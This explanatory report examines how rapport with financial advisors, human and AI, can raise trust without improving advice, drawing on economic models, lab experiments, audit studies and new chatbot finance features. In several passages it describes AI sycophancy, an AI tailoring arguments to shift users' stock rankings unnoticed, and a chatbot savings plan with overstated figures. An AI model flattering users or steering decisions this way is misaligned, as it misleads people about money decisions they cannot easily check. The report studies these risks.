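# When rapport with an AI advisor separates trust from competence

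## What does it mean for trust in an advisor to come apart from competence?

People who take advice about money, health or the law usually know less about the subject than the advisor does. They find it hard to judge how good the advice is, but they can more easily tell whether the advisor listened and whether they left feeling calmer. Researchers have long studied the consequences of this with human advisors, especially financial advisors, whose clients accept fees partly in return for reassurance. The same issue now arises with large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because a great many people have started asking them for advice.

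Suppose a client wants to put $150 a month into an index fund, which tracks a stock market index. Two providers offer funds on the same index. Provider A deducts $1 from each payment and 2% of the final balance. Provider B deducts $2 from each payment and 1% of the final balance. She asks her advisor, who has known her for six years and always remembers to ask about her son. He recommends A. She chooses it and later sends her sister to him.

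A is the wrong fund. It invests $149 of each payment and leaves her 98% of the result, or $146.02 before any growth. B invests $148 and leaves her 99%, or $146.52. Market returns multiply both figures by the same factor, so B pays about a third of one percent more whether shares rise or fall. That makes A a dominated option, one that leaves the client worse off than an available alternative whatever happens. If she paid in less than $100 a month, A would be better. The prices here are invented, but the fee structure comes from an experiment with two funds of this kind in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026).

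She will probably never find out, because in thirty years she will see only her own balance, not the balance she would have had with B. If the market did well she will be pleased with her advisor, and if it did badly she will blame the market. Her loss in this example is small, but many real funds charge a percentage every year, and Greubel and colleagues point out that a fraction of a percentage point compounds into a large sum over three decades. Published expense ratios can also leave out brokerage costs and differences in tax, so even a diligent client may compare the wrong numbers.

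Economists call a service like this a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. A restaurant meal is not one, because the diner can judge it after eating. Some financial advice is easy to check, such as whether a budget adds up, but almost nobody can check whether a pension allocation was sensible. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) treat how easily advice can be checked as one of the basic ways in which financial decisions differ, alongside how much is at stake and how uncertain the outside world is.

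### Trust, reliance and competence

In this report, trust means a client's belief that an advisor is able and well-meaning. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the advice changes the client's decision. Competence is how good the advice is by a standard other than the client's opinion, such as a known correct answer, as with the two funds, or an expert's grade. For human advisors, the grade often comes from an audit study, in which trained testers pose as clients and experts grade the advice the testers receive.

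Warmth is the friendliness and good intent that an advisor's manner conveys. Rapport is the client's sense of a friendly, understanding relationship. Warmth usually helps build rapport, but it can fail to, since many people find a chirpy chatbot irritating.

Trusting an advisor is different from relying on its advice, but questionnaires can make them look the same. When Kapadia and colleagues asked 285 US adults to rate pieces of financial advice, trust was the strongest correlate of whether people said they would feel comfortable following it. But the same people gave both answers in the same survey, and none of them had to act on the advice.

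*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) measured decisions directly and found a much weaker link. Its 240 participants ranked three anonymized pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking the experimenters had picked in advance, and then ranked them again. For half the participants, the AI tailored its arguments to their demographic details and values. Tailoring raised the share who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2% and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move toward the AI's ranking. But participants who received tailored arguments did not rate the AI as detectably more trustworthy, correct, intelligent or likeable than the others did, so the questionnaires alone would not have revealed the effect on their decisions. With 120 people in each group, the study could have missed a small rise in trust.

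The mismatch can also go in the opposite direction. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists thought less of identical advice when it was labeled as coming from AI, but relied on it just as much.

### A simple measure of calibration

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the advisor's competence. Overreliance means following wrong advice. One score for calibration is the share of correct advice that clients follow minus the share of wrong advice they follow. The score is 1 if clients follow all the correct advice and none of the wrong advice, and 0 if they follow both at the same rate. It is negative if they follow wrong advice more often than correct advice, which can happen when the wrong advice is what they hoped to hear.

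Take two invented advisors, one right 9 times in 10 and the other right 6 times in 10. Both are pleasant, and clients of both follow the advice 8 times in 10 whether or not it is right. Over a hundred pieces of advice each, the results look like this:

| | Right 9 times in 10 | Right 6 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice given | 90 | 60 |
| Correct advice followed | 72 | 48 |
| Wrong advice given | 10 | 40 |
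| Wrong advice followed | 8 | 32 |
| Calibration score | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 |

Clients of the weaker advisor act on wrong advice four times as often, but their level of reliance does not reflect this difference. Both advisors might well get the same score on a satisfaction survey.

Clients of the better advisor also score 0, although most of them do fine. The score measures how well clients tell good advice from bad, so it should be read alongside the advisor's accuracy. It also depends on whether it is computed for each advisor separately or for both together. Suppose clients cannot judge any single answer but have learned which advisor is better, so they follow everything from the 9-in-10 advisor and nothing from the other. Across both advisors, they follow 90 of 150 correct pieces of advice and 10 of 50 wrong ones, which gives a score of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Knowing whom to ask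 is a form of calibration, and for a credence good it may be the only form clients can achieve.

The score counts every mistake equally, so a bad pension decision weighs the same as a forgotten subscription. It also works only when there is a right answer. Rahman and colleagues deliberately chose three stocks that a sensible investor could rank in any order, so their experiment can show influence but not overreliance. An experiment could test for both by using two funds, one plainly worse than the other.

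### What warmth is not

A pleasant advisor tends to have several other qualities as well, and experimenters vary them separately because they may have different effects.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good judgment, and it is distinct from warmth. If a client wants to put all her savings into her employer's shares, a warm advisor can sympathize with her loyalty and still tell her it is a bad idea, while a sycophantic advisor tells her it is a good idea, even if his manner is cold.

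Personalization means fitting the manner or the arguments of advice to what is known about the user. In Rahman and colleagues' stock-ranking experiment, tailored arguments reliably changed participants' rankings. The AI also matched its way of talking to some participants' personalities, which they noticed, but this did not reliably change their rankings.

A confident manner can increase an advisor's influence while reducing rapport. Rahman and colleagues describe earlier work by Ruijten in which a dominant AI system persuaded people more but pleased them less. An experiment that makes an AI both friendlier and more assertive therefore can't show which change caused an effect.

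Who clients think is giving the advice can also affect how they judge it. Kapadia and colleagues wrote each recommendation in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online community, keeping the facts and the recommendation the same. They showed each version with a correct label, a false label or no label. Style had the broader effect, mostly on how people rated the message and how safe they thought it was, while the planner's label mainly made the source seem more knowledgeable. People preferred the planner's style even without a label. Since a chatbot can write like a planner on request, that style is weak evidence of a planner's competence.

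### Three routes from rapport to harm

Rapport could harm a client in three ways, and the two invented advisors help to show how they differ.

Rapport may raise trust without improving the advice. For example, a friendlier manner might raise the share of advice that clients follow from 80% to 90%, whether or not the advice is correct. For every hundred pieces of advice, clients of an advisor who is right 60% of the time would then follow six more correct pieces and four more wrong ones. For an advisor who is right 90% of the time, the figures would be nine and one. Whether the extra trust is harmful depends on what the clients would have done otherwise. Someone whose own guesses are right half the time gains by trusting even the weaker advisor more. The extra trust does harm when the client's own judgment was better than the advisor's, or when rapport draws the client away from a less friendly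 advisor who knows more. It is most dangerous under a conflict of interest, where the advisor or its provider gains if the client chooses a particular option, because the errors then all favor that option.

Rapport may also lower the quality of the advice. An advisor who wants to keep a conversation pleasant has a reason to soften bad news or leave it out. If this meant the better advisor went from being right 9 times in 10 to 6 times in 10, and clients kept following its advice at the same rate, they would act on 32 wrong pieces of advice for every hundred given, instead of 8. The calibration score would stay at 0, so only someone checking the advice itself would notice.

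Finally, rapport may stop the client from checking. Suppose clients of the weaker advisor normally look things up and catch half of the wrong advice they would otherwise have followed. They follow 48 of 60 correct pieces and 16 of 40 wrong ones, for a score of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If checking starts to feel rude or unnecessary and they stop, the score drops back to 0. Many people may already skip this step with AI. In a NerdWallet survey that Rahman and colleagues cite, one in five Americans who had followed AI financial advice acted immediately, without asking a follow-up question. We can't tell from this figure whether they checked elsewhere, or whether rapport had anything to do with it.

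An experiment can easily detect one of these routes and miss another. Kapadia and colleagues varied the presentation while keeping the recommendation fixed, as did Rahman and colleagues. That is the right way to isolate a change in trust or reliance, but it can't detect whether a warm manner makes the advice worse. Evidence that a warm manner leaves trust unchanged would therefore not show that warm AI is harmless.

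### Who asks AI for advice, and which products they use

In February 2026, 49% of US adults used AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). One in five adults had used them for medical advice and one in ten for emotional support or advice.

Estimates of how many people use AI for financial guidance depend heavily on the question asked. Kemp, in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, reports a Gallup study in which 18% of Americans who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI tools for it, while 32% had gone to a professional advisor. The survey reached 5,075 adults in March and April, according to Morga (2026). Morga's headline, *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*, refers only to people who had sought guidance. A quarter of adults had not, so the share of all adults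 is closer to one in seven. Surveys that also count looking up information find much higher shares. Greubel and colleagues cite one in which 54% of 836 UK retail investors had used AI for investment-related information.

The Gallup study also found that only 3% of US adults had a great deal of confidence in AI's expertise with money, compared with roughly a quarter for financial advisors. Morga presents this as a disconnect between the sources people trust and the ones they use. That reading has some merit, but the confidence figures cover all adults, including the large majority who never asked an AI about money, so they don't show that the people who use AI distrust it. Confidence was highest in the generations that use AI most, with 36% of millennials having at least some confidence, compared with 15% of baby boomers. Kemp also found that guidance-seekers under financial stress were somewhat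 more likely to use AI (21%) than those content with their finances (15%). Only 14% of the stressed group had seen a professional, compared with 60% of the contented group, so many of the people asking AI may have no second opinion available.

Most of this advice probably comes from general chatbots, but banks have their own assistants too. The best known is Erica, from Bank of America (2026), which 20.6 million people used in 2025. Erica picks from predefined responses rather than using an LLM to write them, which limits how much rapport it can build. Newer assistants are more conversational. In March, Starling Bank's *Starling launches UK’s first Agentic AI financial assistant* (2026) announced a voice and text assistant built on Google's Gemini, and Revolut (2026) began rolling out its own in the UK in April. A bank that also sells loans and savings accounts has a potential conflict of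 interest when its assistant gives advice about them.

Chatbot companies have meanwhile begun to offer features that connect to users' financial accounts. *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic launched a test version of Claude Personal Finance, which can read a subscriber's transactions but cannot move money. OpenAI had already previewed a personal finance feature in ChatGPT for US subscribers to its Pro plan on 15 May 2026 and extended it to the Plus plan on 25 June. Users connect their accounts, and ChatGPT can then draw on their balances, transactions, investments and debts, along with "financial memories" of goals and obligations they have mentioned. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) says that more than 200 million people a month bring money questions to ChatGPT.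 The default model at launch scored 79 out of 100 on the company's own benchmark, which combines accuracy with experts' grades for quality, and OpenAI cautions that the feature does not replace professional advice. OpenAI also plans to let users apply for a recommended credit card inside ChatGPT, through the financial software company Intuit. If OpenAI or Intuit earns a fee when a user applies, the recommendation will carry a conflict of interest.

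OpenAI illustrated the feature with a sample savings plan for a user earning $110,000 a year. The tone is kind. The goal is "not to make life feel overly restricted", the user's shopping is "not extreme", and the suggested limits are supposed to free about $705 a month for extra savings. But that total is too high, and the same answer contains all the figures needed to find the error. The plan puts dining at about $1,620 between 1 February and 9 May, or roughly $500 a month, so the proposed cap of $450 frees about $50, not the $150 to $250 listed. Shopping runs at about $390 a month, so a cap of $300 frees about $90, but the plan again lists $150 to $250. At the user's recent rate of spending, the limits across all five categories free about $230 to $370 a month, yet the plan's first step is an automatic transfer of $500 a month into savings.

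## Why do clients pay advisors who do not outperform?

People paid for pleasant advice of doubtful quality long before chatbots offered it. Economists have known since the 1960s that professional fund managers, on average, earn their clients less than the market after fees. *Money Doctors* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) cites an estimate that the average mutual fund falls short by 0.67 percentage points a year. It also cites studies in which investors trail an index by about 2 points a year after all fees, including those paid to a broker or advisor for choosing the fund.

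A client who wanted only performance could buy a cheap index fund and keep the difference. Gennaioli and colleagues propose that many clients want something else as well. They know little about finance, investing makes them nervous, and they pay someone to make it bearable. The paper's title compares this with medicine, where patients want their own doctor even when any doctor would prescribe the same thing. Its "money doctors" include financial planners, brokers and fund companies, and clients trust them because of personal relationships, familiarity, advertising and "schmoozing", not past results. (Shleifer and Vishny had themselves co-founded a money management firm, and Vishny still owned part of it when the paper appeared.)

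### How trust keeps fees above cost

In the model, a client splits her savings between a bank account and a risky asset, such as a fund of shares. Her decision depends on four quantities:

- R, the excess return, is how much more the risky asset earns than the bank account on average.
- σ² is the variance of that return, meaning its volatility squared. (Gennaioli and colleagues write the variance as plain σ.)
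- f is the manager's fee, as a percentage of the money he manages.
- a is the client's aversion to risk, which is lower when she invests through a manager she trusts.

If she puts a share x of her savings into the risky asset, her benefit compared with leaving everything in the bank is

x(R − f) − (a/2)x²σ²

The first part is her average gain after the fee, and the second is the discomfort of bearing the risk. Doubling x doubles the gain but quadruples the discomfort, so the best share lies somewhere in between:

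x = (R − f) / (aσ²)

At that share, her benefit is (R − f)² / (2aσ²). Trust affects this benefit only by lowering a. The same fund feels less risky with a manager she trusts, so she buys more of it and is willing to pay a fee.

Competition ought to push that fee down. The model has two managers who sell the same asset and whose costs are zero. Half the clients prefer one manager and half prefer the other. If a client's favorite charges slightly more than his rival she stays, because moving would make her more anxious. Each manager can therefore charge something without losing everyone, and in equilibrium both charge

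f = θ/(1 + θ) × R/2

Here θ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far clients' trust in their second choice can fall short of their trust in their favorite. If they trust both managers equally, θ is 0 and so is the fee. When θ is 1, the managers take a quarter of the excess return. Because the fee is a share of R, riskier assets with higher average returns have higher fees, which fits what researchers observe in real funds.

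The overall level of anxiety, a, does not appear in this formula. A manager can charge more only if clients trust him more than they trust his competitors. In this model, years of shared history with one advisor would therefore raise fees, but a friendly manner that every competitor can copy would not.

### What the fee buys

Suppose a client has $100,000. Shares beat the bank by 6% a year on average, with a volatility of 20%, so the variance is 0.04. The manager charges 1.5%, which happens to be the highest fee the formula allows when R is 6%. Her aversion to risk is 6 when she invests on her own and 3 when she invests through him. (In the paper, an investor on her own is infinitely anxious and buys no risky assets at all. A finite number lets us compare the two options.)

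| | On her own | With the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Share of savings invested | 25% | 37.5% |
| Average yearly gain over the bank, after the fee | $1,500 | $1,688 |
| Volatility of her savings | $5,000 | $7,500 |
| Benefit as she perceives it | $750 | $844 |
| Benefit judged at an aversion of 6 | $750 | $0 |

She perceives a benefit of 0.75% of her savings from investing alone and about 0.84% from investing with the manager, so she hires him. She would hire him at any fee up to about 1.76%.

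The last row shows a very different result for the same portfolio because it uses the risk aversion she has on her own. By that measure, the extra risk cancels her entire average gain. She would have done as well leaving the money in the bank, and better buying a smaller amount of the fund herself.

The right row to use depends on what the manager has done for her. If he makes the risk easier to live with, so that she worries less through a bad year, then her risk aversion should be set at 3 and the fee is worth paying. If he has only made the fund seem safer than it is, it should be set at 6. We can't tell which from the amount she invests, because a client whose aversion stays at 6 but who believes the variance is half its true size would also invest 37.5%.

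Lowering the fee would not solve the second problem, because a lower fee leads the client to take still more risk. If misplaced trust halves her aversion to risk, the managed portfolio is worth nothing to her at any fee. If it cuts her aversion by more than half, she ends up worse off than with a bank account, even if the manager charges nothing.

Gennaioli and colleagues mostly treat the relief as a real benefit. They acknowledge that trust may be partly an illusion, but argue that clients may still gain, because they invest in an asset with a higher return and feel less anxious about it. This is plausible for someone who would otherwise never invest. If her considered risk aversion were 4, and only anxiety kept her money in the bank, the managed portfolio would be worth about $560 a year to her. The argument is much less plausible for someone who would have bought an index fund anyway.

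### Why managers go along with clients' mistakes

So far, we have assumed that clients know what the fund is likely to earn. Gennaioli and colleagues then consider clients who misjudge this, for instance because they expect investments that did well last year to keep doing well, while the managers have more accurate expectations.

Suppose a fund of fashionable technology shares will beat the bank by 4% a year, but the client expects it to do so by 8%. Her risk aversion is still 3, the fund's volatility is still 20%, and the fee is still a quarter of the excess return she expects. She pays 2% and puts half of her $100,000 in savings into the fund, so the manager collects $1,000 a year. If he persuaded her that the true figure was 4%, he could charge only 1%, she would invest a quarter of her savings, and his income would fall to $250. His revenue rises with the square of the excess return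 she expects, because optimism raises both the fee she accepts and the amount she invests.

The manager therefore panders to the client, and he can do it without lying, by offering the fashionable fund and letting her buy it. In audit studies, researchers have found real advisors encouraging this kind of return-chasing. Sycophancy in AI models closely parallels this behavior.

Concern for reputation can stop a manager from pandering, since his clients will eventually be disappointed. In a version of the model with two rounds of investing, it does so when clients trust both managers equally. Competition has already driven current profits to zero, so a manager loses nothing by buying the unfashionable asset and looking skilled later. When clients would never leave their favorite manager, pandering costs him less and earns him more now. He panders if he is impatient enough, or if returns are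 so noisy that clients learn little about his skill from them. Gennaioli and colleagues could not solve the general case between these two extremes. Their example of pandering is the internet bubble, when fund managers who specialized in cheap shares began buying technology stocks under the label "growth-at-the-right-price".

All of this assumes that trust never responds to returns. Real clients sometimes leave after bad results, so the model probably overstates how secure a pandering manager is. But it shows how managers can profit from uncalibrated trust even in a competitive market with no fraud.

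### Testing the model in the laboratory

Germann, Loos and Weber (2018), in *Trust and Delegated Investing*, tested the central step, from trust to risk-taking, on 114 participants at the University of Mannheim, nearly all students. The participants first played a trust game. Each chose how much of 100 tokens to send to a stranger, the experimenters tripled that amount, and the stranger chose how much to return. The experimenters classed people who returned more as more trustworthy.

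Each participant then split 100 tokens between a safe asset that earned nothing and a risky one with an average return of 6% and a volatility of 20%, the same figures as in the example above. They made this choice once for each of two "managers", who were other participants, after seeing how much each had been willing to return in the trust game. The managers had no influence on the investment and did not receive the fees. Both offered the same risky asset, and participants could see its expected return on the screen. Apart from their trustworthiness, the managers differed only in their fees, which were 1.5% for the more trustworthy one and 0.75% for the other.

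Participants invested 46.15% of their money with the trustworthy, expensive manager and 29.27% with the cheaper one. They had noticed the fee, since they invested more with the cheaper manager when both had returned the same amount (32.71% against 25.73%), although that difference was only marginally significant.

Germann and colleagues conclude that investors benefited, because their expected return after fees rose from about 1.5% to 2.1%. But portfolio volatility rose faster, from about 5.9% to 9.2%, so investors earned less for each unit of risk. If participants chose the way the model assumes, these averages imply a risk aversion of about 4.5 with the less trusted manager and 2.4 with the more trusted one. The halving in the worked example is therefore realistic, and real cases raise the same doubt about which of the two values should be used to judge the result.

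In a second task, participants stated what fee they would accept to hold the same investment through another manager when the first charged 0.75%. On average, they accepted 1.95% if the second manager was more trustworthy and 0.84% if the two were equally trustworthy. No money depended on these answers, so they are weaker evidence than the investment choices.

After the experiment, 66 of the 114 participants said they believed the more trustworthy managers could deliver better performance, although the screen had shown identical expected returns. Some may have been justifying their choices afterward, and the others had mistaken generosity for competence. Among the 36 who rejected this belief, the gap between the two managers was still 14 percentage points, so the mistake can't explain the whole effect.

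The wish to reward a generous manager was harder to rule out. Half the participants said it had motivated them, even though the managers gained nothing. Among the 36 who said it had not, the gap shrank to about 9 points and was no longer statistically significant. The published version, *Trust and delegated investing* (Germann, Mertes and colleagues, 2025), concludes that lower aversion to risk can be enough to produce the effect. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Trust vs fees*, it includes two further experiments. One brought in new investors, who had less reason to reward managers they had never played with. The other asked participants to judge managers' trustworthiness from pictures, which are much closer than a trust game to the cues a client gets from a pleasant advisor.

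*Are Financial Advisors Money Doctors or Charlatans?* (Sun, Gibbert and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would pay more for a trusted advisor. For 30 rounds, 104 online participants saw one advisor recommend the obviously better of two investments and explain why, while another recommended the worse one without explanation. In the next phase, the investments changed and both advisors charged for advice, which was now identical. At equal prices, 20 participants bought from the trusted advisor and 3 from the other. When the trusted advisor cost twice as much, 27 bought from that advisor and 9 from the other, even though the advice was the same.

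Sun and colleagues go too far in saying these results prove the Money Doctors argument. The drop in the trusted advisor's share, from 87% to 75%, was not statistically significant, but with only 59 buyers the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of price. Participants also kept only 1% of their winnings, so the higher price cost them about half a cent. The trusted advisor had earned that trust by being right 30 times in a row. It is sensible to pay more for a good track record, which is the one source of trust that Gennaioli and colleagues exclude.

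### Other reasons to hand over a decision

Besides calm, some clients may be paying to avoid making the decision themselves. In *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions*, Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2026) gave about 800 online investors the chance to pay 10 pence or £1 to copy an earlier participant's choice. In the simplest task, the two options were the same coin-flip bet with heads and tails swapped, so neither choice could be better, yet about half the investors delegated it. Freer and colleagues attribute this to blame shifting, in a broad sense that includes any wish to avoid making the decision oneself.

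Delegation rose by about 11 percentage points when the task became complicated, but it didn't rise when the options differed in risk. This suggests that people weren't delegating to make risk more acceptable. Many investors also chose whom to delegate to by past earnings, which were mostly luck. When they could see both earnings and a rating of decision quality, about half of those who delegated chose someone with high earnings and a low rating.

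Freer and colleagues found no evidence that delegation makes risk more acceptable. This counts against the idea that people hire advisors mainly to calm their nerves. It counts less against the finding that trust makes clients bolder, because these investors were copying strangers they knew only by a letter and a few ratings. Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues found some support for the Money Doctors view in *Delegation Decisions in Finance*. According to Freer and colleagues, clients in that experiment asked the experts to take more risk than the clients believed they had taken themselves. The clients also delegated more readily to investment algorithms than to finance professionals, so they don't seem to need a human relationship before they hand over a decision.

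### When reassurance is worth paying for

Without an expensive advisor, anxious people may leave their money in a savings account for decades. Gennaioli and colleagues cite work by Chalmers and Reuter, which found that among people whose demographics made them likely to use an advisor, those who did had portfolios with considerably more exposure to the stock market than those who did not. If shares keep outperforming bank accounts, some of these clients will retire richer for having used an advisor, even though the advisor never beat the market.

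In medicine and psychotherapy, the relationship may also be part of the treatment. Psychotherapists call the collaboration between therapist and patient the alliance, which includes a personal bond and agreement on goals and methods. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) combined 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of 0.278 between the alliance and treatment outcome, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcomes. The correlation was almost the same in 23 samples of internet therapy.

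The correlation between alliance and outcome doesn't seem to come from satisfied patients giving high marks to everything, because it was nearly as high for outcomes such as dropout, days of sobriety and readmission to hospital (0.23) as for patients' own ratings (0.25). It is harder to rule out that patients like their therapists because they are already improving. The correlation was stronger when researchers measured the alliance late in treatment (0.30) than in the first five sessions (0.22). Improvement that strengthens the alliance would produce this pattern, but measurements taken close together also tend to correlate more.

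Other studies suggest that the alliance and the patient's symptoms affect each other. *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden* describes an analysis of the first seven sessions in which this appeared to happen within individual patients, with a better alliance accompanying milder symptoms. *Psychotherapy Works* reports that therapists who form better alliances on average also get somewhat better results. But *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes* (Flückiger, Del Re et al., 2020) describes a continuing debate over whether the alliance is only a by-product of the patient's initial condition or of other parts of the treatment.

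A randomized trial gives more direct evidence of cause. Kaptchuk and colleagues assigned 262 patients with irritable bowel syndrome to a supportive relationship with a practitioner, a limited one or a waiting list (Quilty and Conboy, 2012, *Relationship of treatment beliefs to subject blinding*). Patients in the first two groups received three weeks of sham acupuncture with a device that only appears to pierce the skin, which let the researchers isolate the effect of the relationship. The supportive group reported more improvement than the limited group. However, *When Your Doctor “Gets It” and “Gets You”*, a review of warmth and competence in medicine, notes that the supportive practitioners also behaved as if they were highly competent. They mentioned their long experience with the treatment and paused for 20 seconds of thoughtful silence, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit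 came from warmth alone.

For someone with depression or bowel pain, feeling better is a large part of getting better. But reassurance can improve an investor's finances only by changing what she does, mainly by getting her to invest and to stay invested when prices fall.

The evidence on staying invested is less encouraging. Germann and colleagues cite a study by Dorn and Weber of private investors during the financial crisis. Those who had left all their share investments to fund managers were almost twice as likely to quit the stock market as those who had picked individual shares. They also cite Kostovetsky, who found that clients withdrew about 7% of a fund's assets in the year after its management company announced a change of owner. Some of these clients' willingness to bear risk seems to have depended on their relationship with the manager, and it disappeared when that relationship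 was disrupted.

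## What do checks on trusted human advisors find?

Clients can seldom judge the advice themselves, so researchers have checked it with audit studies, and regulators have graded the plans that real clients received.

The money doctors model predicts that advisors will go along with clients' mistakes when the mistakes are profitable for the advisor. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) tested something close to this in *The Market for Financial Advice*, a US audit study. Testers posed as clients who already had a portfolio. Some portfolios had a flaw that suits an advisor, such as chasing investments that had recently done well. Others ran against the advisor's interests because they were full of shares in the client's own employer or consisted of very cheap index funds.

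Advisors pushed actively managed funds with higher fees even when the client already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio of index funds. This is the most useful test because that portfolio had little wrong with it, so an advisor who only wanted to please the client would have praised it and left it alone. Advisors also encouraged return-chasing clients to continue. They tended to support a client's mistake when it was good for business and to argue against sound choices that earned them little.

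An advisor would find it much harder to defend bad advice about life insurance in India than advice about active funds, where they could say that experts disagree, or about the testers' portfolios, where they could say that there was no single right answer.

### Insurance agents and a dominated product

Term life insurance pays out only if the client dies during the policy. Whole life and endowment policies add savings, so the client also gets money back at the end. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, compared policies of the second kind with a cheap term policy plus government savings certificates, which guaranteed 8% a year. This is how one private insurer's ten-year policy compared, in rupees, for a 35-year-old man:

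| | Savings-linked policy | Term policy plus savings |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment | 15,140 | 3,409 + 11,731 = 15,140 |
| Payout if he dies within ten years | 200,000 to 216,000 | 2,050,000, plus his savings |
| Cash after ten years if he lives | 137,782 | 169,942 |

For the same money, the second option gives his family almost ten times as much if he dies and him 23% more if he doesn't. He can also withdraw his savings early, whereas clients who cash in an investment-type policy early may lose more than 70% of its accrued value.

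The savings-linked policy has one possible advantage, which is that it penalizes clients for stopping, and a client who can't make himself save might want that. After every agent in the first two dozen or so pilot visits proposed such a policy, Anagol and colleagues changed the script to rule out this reason in cases where term insurance was supposed to be the right answer. The tester now asked for risk coverage and said he preferred to do any saving in a bank. Agents still recommended term insurance in only 9% of the pilot visits.

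The main experiment randomly varied three things. Half the testers said they wanted to protect their families at an affordable cost, which calls for term insurance. The other half said they wanted to save but lacked the discipline to do it alone, which makes whole life defensible. Each tester also mentioned hearing good things about one of the two products, whether or not it suited their stated need, from either a friend or a competing agent.

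When the client needed term insurance, 5% of agents recommended only that, and 74% recommended only whole life. Agents were 12 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in their recommendation when the client stated a need for it, and 10 points more likely when the client said they had heard it was a good product. The client's belief therefore affected recommendations about as much as the client's need did. In both cases, agents mostly added a term policy to a whole life one, which makes little sense for someone who asked for cheap protection.

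Agents went along with clients' mistaken beliefs even when the more suitable product paid a higher commission. Anagol and colleagues think this is because contradicting a client can lose the sale. An agent who wants to close the sale that day does better to accept a smaller commission than to argue. This is sycophancy, and it shows that a commission can corrupt advice without always pushing it toward the most expensive product.

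Agents proposed similar yearly payments whichever type of insurance they recommended, but very different amounts of coverage. For testers with the same income and family, agents who recommended term insurance proposed about 2.3 million rupees of coverage for about 31,000 rupees a year, while those who recommended whole life proposed about 522,000 rupees of coverage for about 28,000 a year. Testers reported that agents usually began by estimating what the client could afford to pay, and rarely began by asking how much money the family would need.

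To protect the quality of their data, Anagol and colleagues had testers memorize their scripts and hand in each agent's business card. The testers did not know the hypotheses. Some of their visits were to an insurance agent whom the researchers knew, though the testers were unaware of this. That agent found no significant problem with how they followed the script. The three testers who stayed to the end got a bonus to spend on a life policy of their own, and all three bought term insurance. The 2017 journal version keeps the central findings that agents overwhelmingly recommend dominated products with high commissions and cater to customers' wrong beliefs.

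The study can't measure how much harm trust did, because the testers and agents were strangers whose visits averaged 35 minutes. It also leaves out any good the agents do by persuading people to buy insurance at all. Someone who buys an overpriced policy may still leave his family better off than someone who buys nothing.

### Identical bonds at two prices

Testers don't spend their own money, so it matters whether real clients act on advice like this. In *Brokers versus Retail Investors*, Egan (2019) examined US sales of reverse convertible bonds, which pay high interest but may repay the investor in shares if the share price has fallen far enough. Some of these bonds were on the market at the same time and identical except that one was more expensive, which made the expensive one strictly worse for the investor.

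Clients bought more of the expensive version. Bad luck in shopping around would explain some of those purchases, but not why the worse deal outsold the better one. Brokers typically earned twice the fee on the more expensive bonds, and Egan's 2014 draft put the difference at 1.12 percentage points, or $112 on a $10,000 purchase. The bond's issuer paid the fee, according to a summary by Alpha Architect (2020), so the client didn't receive a bill that might have prompted a question.

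Egan attributes the bad purchases partly to these incentives. Sales records show that many investors bought a product that a competent and disinterested advisor would have steered them away from, but they can't show what the brokers said or believed, or whether clients who liked their broker were easier to sell to. Anagol and colleagues cite similar evidence from Bergstresser and colleagues, who found that US mutual funds sold through brokers did worse than those sold in other ways, even before subtracting their higher fees.

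### Clients who rated poor advice highly

In 2012 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) published a study that compared experts' grades of retirement advice with clients' opinions of it. The study followed 64 people who had decided for themselves to get advice and had picked their own advisors. ASIC's analysts graded each piece of advice using benchmarks they had developed with a 12-person panel from the industry, the financial ombudsman and a consumer body. They rated two of the 64 pieces of advice good, 58% adequate and 39% poor. The advice rated poor failed the legal requirement that an advisor have a reasonable basis for a recommendation.

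According to InvestSMART, 86% of the clients rated the advice they received as good, 5% rated it as poor, and 81% trusted it "a lot".

Comparing the clients' 86% with the experts' 3% exaggerates the problem, because ASIC set a high bar for "good" and a client who calls adequate advice good has not made a serious mistake. Another article from InvestSMART (2012) called early reports of a 97% failure rate overblown. The 39% of advice that was poor, which went to 25 clients, is a better test. Only about three people in the whole study rated their advice poor. If everyone answered, nine clients didn't call their advice good. Even if all nine had received poor advice, the other 16 clients who received it called it good. By the same arithmetic, at least 13 of the 25 trusted their advice a lot.

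The real numbers may be higher than these minimums. But the percentages alone don't show that trust was unrelated to the quality of the advice. Every client with adequate advice may have trusted it, while only half of those with poor advice did. Or clients with poor advice may have been the more trusting group.

Some evidence points to the second possibility. In the speech *ASIC's financial adviser work for 2012–13*, Kell (2012), one of the regulator's commissioners, said that some clients who got better advice rated it lower than others rated poor advice. Their advisors had told them their goals were unrealistic and they needed to control their debts, save more and work longer. Kell gave no number, so this may describe only a few people. Still, it means that clients sometimes rewarded advisors with good ratings for leaving out bad news.

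Clients missed some of the faults ASIC found partly because these were often omissions, which take some expertise to notice in a well-organized plan. About 44% of the written advice did not consider how long the client's money would last in retirement. Roughly a third contained no cash flow projection, in some cases for valid reasons. Some advisors did not discuss the client's debts, and some recommended switching products without mentioning the features the client would lose.

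In its earlier 2006 survey of advice about switching pension funds, ASIC also found that consumers could rarely detect bad advice.

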